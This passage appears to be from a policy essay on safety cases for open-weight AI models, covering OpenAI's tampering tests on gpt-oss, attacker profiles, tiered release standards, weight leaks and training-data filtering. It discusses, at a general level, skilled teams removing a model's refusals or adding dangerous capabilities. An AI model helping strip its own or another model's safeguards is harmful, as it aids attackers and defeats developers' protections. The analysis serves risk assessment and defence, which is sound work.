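OpenAI estimated that its altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve most of a set of hacking challenges. If each attempt took an hour (an assumption made here only for illustration), one computer would need about 15 days, and ten computers about a day and a half. That delay would stop an impulsive attacker but hardly hinder a patient one, so the estimate means little unless the developer says how much time and money it assumes an attacker has.

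Open-weight developers would need at least two profiles for each threat. One describes the skilled team that removes a model's refusals or adds dangerous skills, and the other describes the much less skilled person who downloads the result. OpenAI simulated the skilled team, but its biology threshold concerns the less skilled person. Zhang's scales would make that gap easier to see, but they wouldn't settle how much risk is too much, which Zhang leaves for later work.

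### Other ways to improve a justification

Petropoulos and colleagues want shared, tiered standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users with approved purposes. Common standards would reduce developers' freedom to choose their own tests. Restricting weights to verified users is more fragile, because a single leak permanently ends the restriction, as happened with the first LLaMA.

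Casper and colleagues propose better methods for testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages and tracing copies. These would produce evidence that the published cases lack. They also discuss filtering dangerous material out of the training data. One recent filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Removing whole fields of knowledge seems to hold up better under attack than removing narrow topics, which may be why OpenAI's milder filtering made so little difference in biology.

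Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The evidence for other safeguards is also immature. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates the available techniques for monitoring and managing open-weight risk, but describes the ratings as its technical staff's best guesses. A developer that cites one of these safeguards should therefore publish the results of its own attacks on that safeguard.
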